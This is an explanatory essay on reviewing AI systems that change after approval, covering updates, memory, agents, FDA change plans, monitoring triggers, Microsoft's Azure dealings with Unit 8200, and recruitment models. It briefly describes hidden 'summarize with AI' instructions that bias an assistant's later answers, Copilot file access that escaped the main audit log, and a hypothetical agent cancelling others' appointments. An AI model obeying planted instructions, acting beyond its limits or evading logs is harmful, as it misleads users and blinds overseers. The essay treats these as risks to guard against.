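Even a conscientious signatory may defer to the AI. *EthicAlly* cites a warning that committee members may engage less deeply if they believe an AI has already done the hard work. In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, one participant said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. Another said nobody in the group had wanted to use the tool until they had come up with their own ideas. A review body could require members to write down their concerns and a provisional verdict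 before they see the model's.

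## How can a system be reviewed if it changes or has no fixed use?

An approval covers one version of a system in one use, and both can change without any decision by the review body. Suppose the hospital's discharge chatbot passes its review after 3,000 tests without a failure, and six weeks later the supplier replaces the language model behind it. The chatbot looks the same to patients, but the tests were run on the old model.

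### Updates, memory and new uses

An updated model can be better on average but worse at something that matters to one customer, such as recognising a blood clot from a patient's own words. The hospital would also have to start collecting evidence again after each update. If the supplier updated the model every month, a nurse who reads 50 conversations a week would check about 200 for each version. Even if all 200 were fine, the failure rate could still be up to 1.5% under the 3/*n* rule.

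An application that remembers its users can change without an update. Suppose a patient tells the chatbot in the first week that she is a retired nurse and hates being told to see a doctor. When she mentions chest pain in the third week, the chatbot may urge her less firmly to get medical help. Reviewers who began every test with a blank conversation would miss this. Outsiders can also exploit memory. Microsoft describes attackers who hide instructions behind "summarize with AI" buttons, so that a user's assistant keeps favouring certain sources or products in later conversations.

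Customers can also use an unchanged system for a new purpose. A family doctor might offer the hospital's chatbot to patients who have never had surgery. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes a category of "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that the company didn't design or test a system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. A maker can list these uses to warn its customers, but it can list only the ones it has thought of.

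### Agents that choose their own steps

The user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to make sure discharged patients attend their follow-up appointments. The agent might send reminders, but it might also ring a patient's employer or cancel someone else's appointment to free a slot. Reviewers can't list all the outcomes, because an agent that has ten tools and takes eight steps can use them in 100 million different sequences, without counting the different messages it might write.

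Reviewers can examine an agent's limits instead, such as which records it can open and which actions need a person's approval. Microsoft offers customers tools for setting these limits and for blocking an agent. A hospital could let its agent send reminders freely but have a clerk approve every cancellation.

Permitted steps can still cause harm in combination. An agent allowed to read the patient list and send emails could email the list to the wrong person without exceeding either permission. Approval also becomes less useful as requests increase, because a clerk who gets 300 a day may stop reading them.

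### Reviewing the application again

Reviews at fixed intervals, such as the six or 12 months that China requires, are easy to enforce. But if a harmful change is equally likely at any time of year, a yearly schedule would leave it unreviewed for six months on average.

Reviewing after every material change is faster, but someone has to notice the change and accept that it is material. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's medical device rules have no direct equivalent of this term. A manufacturer covered by both may therefore have to assess the same update under each set of rules.

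A review body could use a simpler rule and treat a change as material if it would alter an answer in the original file. A new colour scheme usually wouldn't count, but a new language model always would, because the file's test results would no longer apply.

Aucouturier and Grinbaum want AI ethics specialists on research ethics committees to do this follow-up, but warn that giving committees more work without more resources could make their reviews worse. One way to limit the work is to follow risky projects closely and check the others only when something changes.

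### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can approve some future changes to a device together with the device itself. To get this approval, a manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

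- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Releasing an update that misses the plan's performance targets would probably require a new application. In the 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA warned that it could seize devices or seek an injunction if a manufacturer departed from its plan.

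*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers kept the patients in the final test separate from those in the training data, and checked that results for subgroups were no worse than the previous version's.

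A fixed target is important because small losses add up. If each update may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could all pass and together lower accuracy by ten points. A plan that compares each subgroup's results only with those from the previous version allows this kind of decline within subgroups.

These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one. According to *AEGIS*, more than 1,500 devices had been authorised by June 2026, and most manufacturers avoid the problem by keeping the software fixed after approval.

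A plan can include only changes that the manufacturer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this limitation about an EU proposal to adopt such plans. The hospital can't foresee how its supplier will change the language model next spring, but it could ask for a contract that keeps the old version running for three months after each update, so that staff have time to test the new one.

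A plan also doesn't help if the software stays the same while the patients change. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

### Monitoring with triggers for withdrawal

To catch a gradual decline, the hospital could add a monthly complaint count to its triggers for withdrawing the chatbot. Suppose it averages two complaints a month and will suspend the chatbot if it gets five. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone would produce five or more about once every 19 months. If the true rate doubled to four a month, the hospital would have a 37% chance of reaching the trigger in any one month and a 75% chance within three. A lower trigger would work faster but cause more false alarms, which are worth accepting when the complaints are about dangerous advice but not when they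 are about clumsy wording.

Microsoft uses this kind of trigger for an agent that advises customers on the company's products. The teams run automated tests to check that the agent's answers are safe and match their sources, and they halt deployment if the results fall below a set standard.

Monitoring depends on complete records. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, so a customer who relied on that log alone would have missed this activity. Microsoft had recorded it in a separate system. The company searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that customers had been harmed.

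### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A supplier can prohibit harmful uses by contract without listing each one, then cut off customers who break the rules. To do that, it has to find out what they are doing. Microsoft had great difficulty doing this with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit.

In late 2021, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the two organisations began working together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, draws on leaked documents and 11 sources. The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. The documents don't appear to state the ultimate purpose, but an intelligence source said that executives at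 Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians and that the work concerned cybersecurity.

In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned internally that foreign laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting such services. A reviewer at Microsoft could have identified the same risk by asking whose voices were in the files.

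After complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Arab News reported that this finding was understood to rest on assurances from staff in Israel.

On August 6, the journalists reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Intelligence sources said the military had used the calls to plan air strikes, and some said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The military said it acts in accordance with international law.

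Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. By the time of the announcement, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, reportedly intending to store them with Amazon, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The surveillance therefore probably continued without Microsoft's support.

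Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company had also promised not to look at its customers' content. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the journalists' sources had information the company couldn't access because of that promise. Still, the investigators found their evidence in Microsoft's own business records, including records of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands. Heavy storage use doesn't prove surveillance, but it would have been a good reason to question the customer earlier.

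Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announces better checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews as circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. It doesn't mention whether the company's Sensitive Uses team saw the project. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the investigators never examined what the military had stored.

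A stronger contract would let an independent inspector check how a high-risk customer uses the service. An intelligence agency would probably refuse inspection and choose a supplier that didn't require it, so this would work only if all the main suppliers did.

### A general-purpose model in a recruitment firm

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to a recruitment firm, which uses it to rank applicants' CVs for employers. The developer doesn't know which jobs are on offer or whether recruiters ever read the bottom half of the ranking. The firm knows both, but it can't see what the model learned in training or what the next update will change.

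| Possible outcome | Who could find out? | Who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A CV scores lower with a foreign-sounding name | Both, by swapping names on test CVs | The maker by retraining, or the firm by removing names |
| Parents who took a career break rank too low | The firm, by having recruiters read low-ranked CVs | The firm, by changing its instructions or dropping the ranking |
| An update changes the ranking | The maker knows the date, and the firm can measure the effect | The maker by keeping the old version available, or the firm by testing before it switches |
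| The firm uses the model to guess who might join a union | The firm | The firm, or the maker if it learns of the use and ends access |
| Many firms reject the same suitable person | No single firm | Nobody acting alone |

Neither review would detect the last outcome. Suppose five firms each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject about one suitable applicant in 3,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each firm, all five reject the same 20%. Each firm's error rate is 20% in both cases, so even a careful review of each firm would find no difference.

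The maker could detect the pattern by comparing results across its customers, but its privacy promises might prevent that, as they did with Azure. A regulator could collect the results instead. The firms could also reduce the harm by having recruiters read a random sample of the CVs that the model ranked low.

Other harms can be missed because the maker and the firm each rely on the other to check for them. The maker may state in its documentation that customers should test for bias, while the firm assumes that a well-known maker has already done so. Microsoft now has separate internal rules for developing AI and for deploying other companies' applications. When its staff deploy one, they must read the developer's documentation, assess foreseeable misuse, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. When possible, they also work with the developer on any problems that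 appear later.

A small recruitment firm may have nobody who can test a model, so its contract should require the model's maker to supply results from tests on hiring tasks and give notice of updates. The firm would still have to test the model on its own vacancies, tell applicants that the model ranks them, and handle their complaints.

### Is application-by-application review outdated?

One view is that general-purpose models have made reviews of individual applications obsolete. A model may have millions of uses, and most have no review body. A teacher who asks a chatbot to mark essays won't convene a committee, and the model may have changed by the time a committee has met. Microsoft argues that static assessments work less well for agents. On this view, reviewers should concentrate on the model and on safeguards that apply wherever people use it. For example, Copilot Cowork refuses to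 evaluate individual employees, which protects workers even when their employers don't review how they use AI.

This works well for capabilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because reviewers can object to something like instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing the user's job. Microsoft checks whether its most capable models could substantially help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce such a risk enough.

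The opposing view is that a system's moral acceptability depends on how it is used, and most capabilities fit this view. Software that transcribes phone calls can help a deaf person follow a conversation or help an army search the conversations of a whole population. A maker that removed the feature to stop the army would also harm the deaf person. No test of Azure's storage could have revealed what was wrong with Unit 8200's project, because the storage worked as intended. A reviewer would have needed to know who was storing the calls, whose calls they were and what the unit would do with them.

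The second view is more convincing about how to reach a moral verdict, but the first is right that committees can't keep up with every use. Makers can block the few uses that are wrong almost everywhere, and organisations can review uses that affect people's health, work or rights. An approval should name the model version, the use and any actions the system may take by itself, and it should lapse if any of these changes. The recruitment firm might need only an afternoon to repeat its tests after a routine update, but it would need a new review before it started rejecting applicants without a recruiter reading their CVs.
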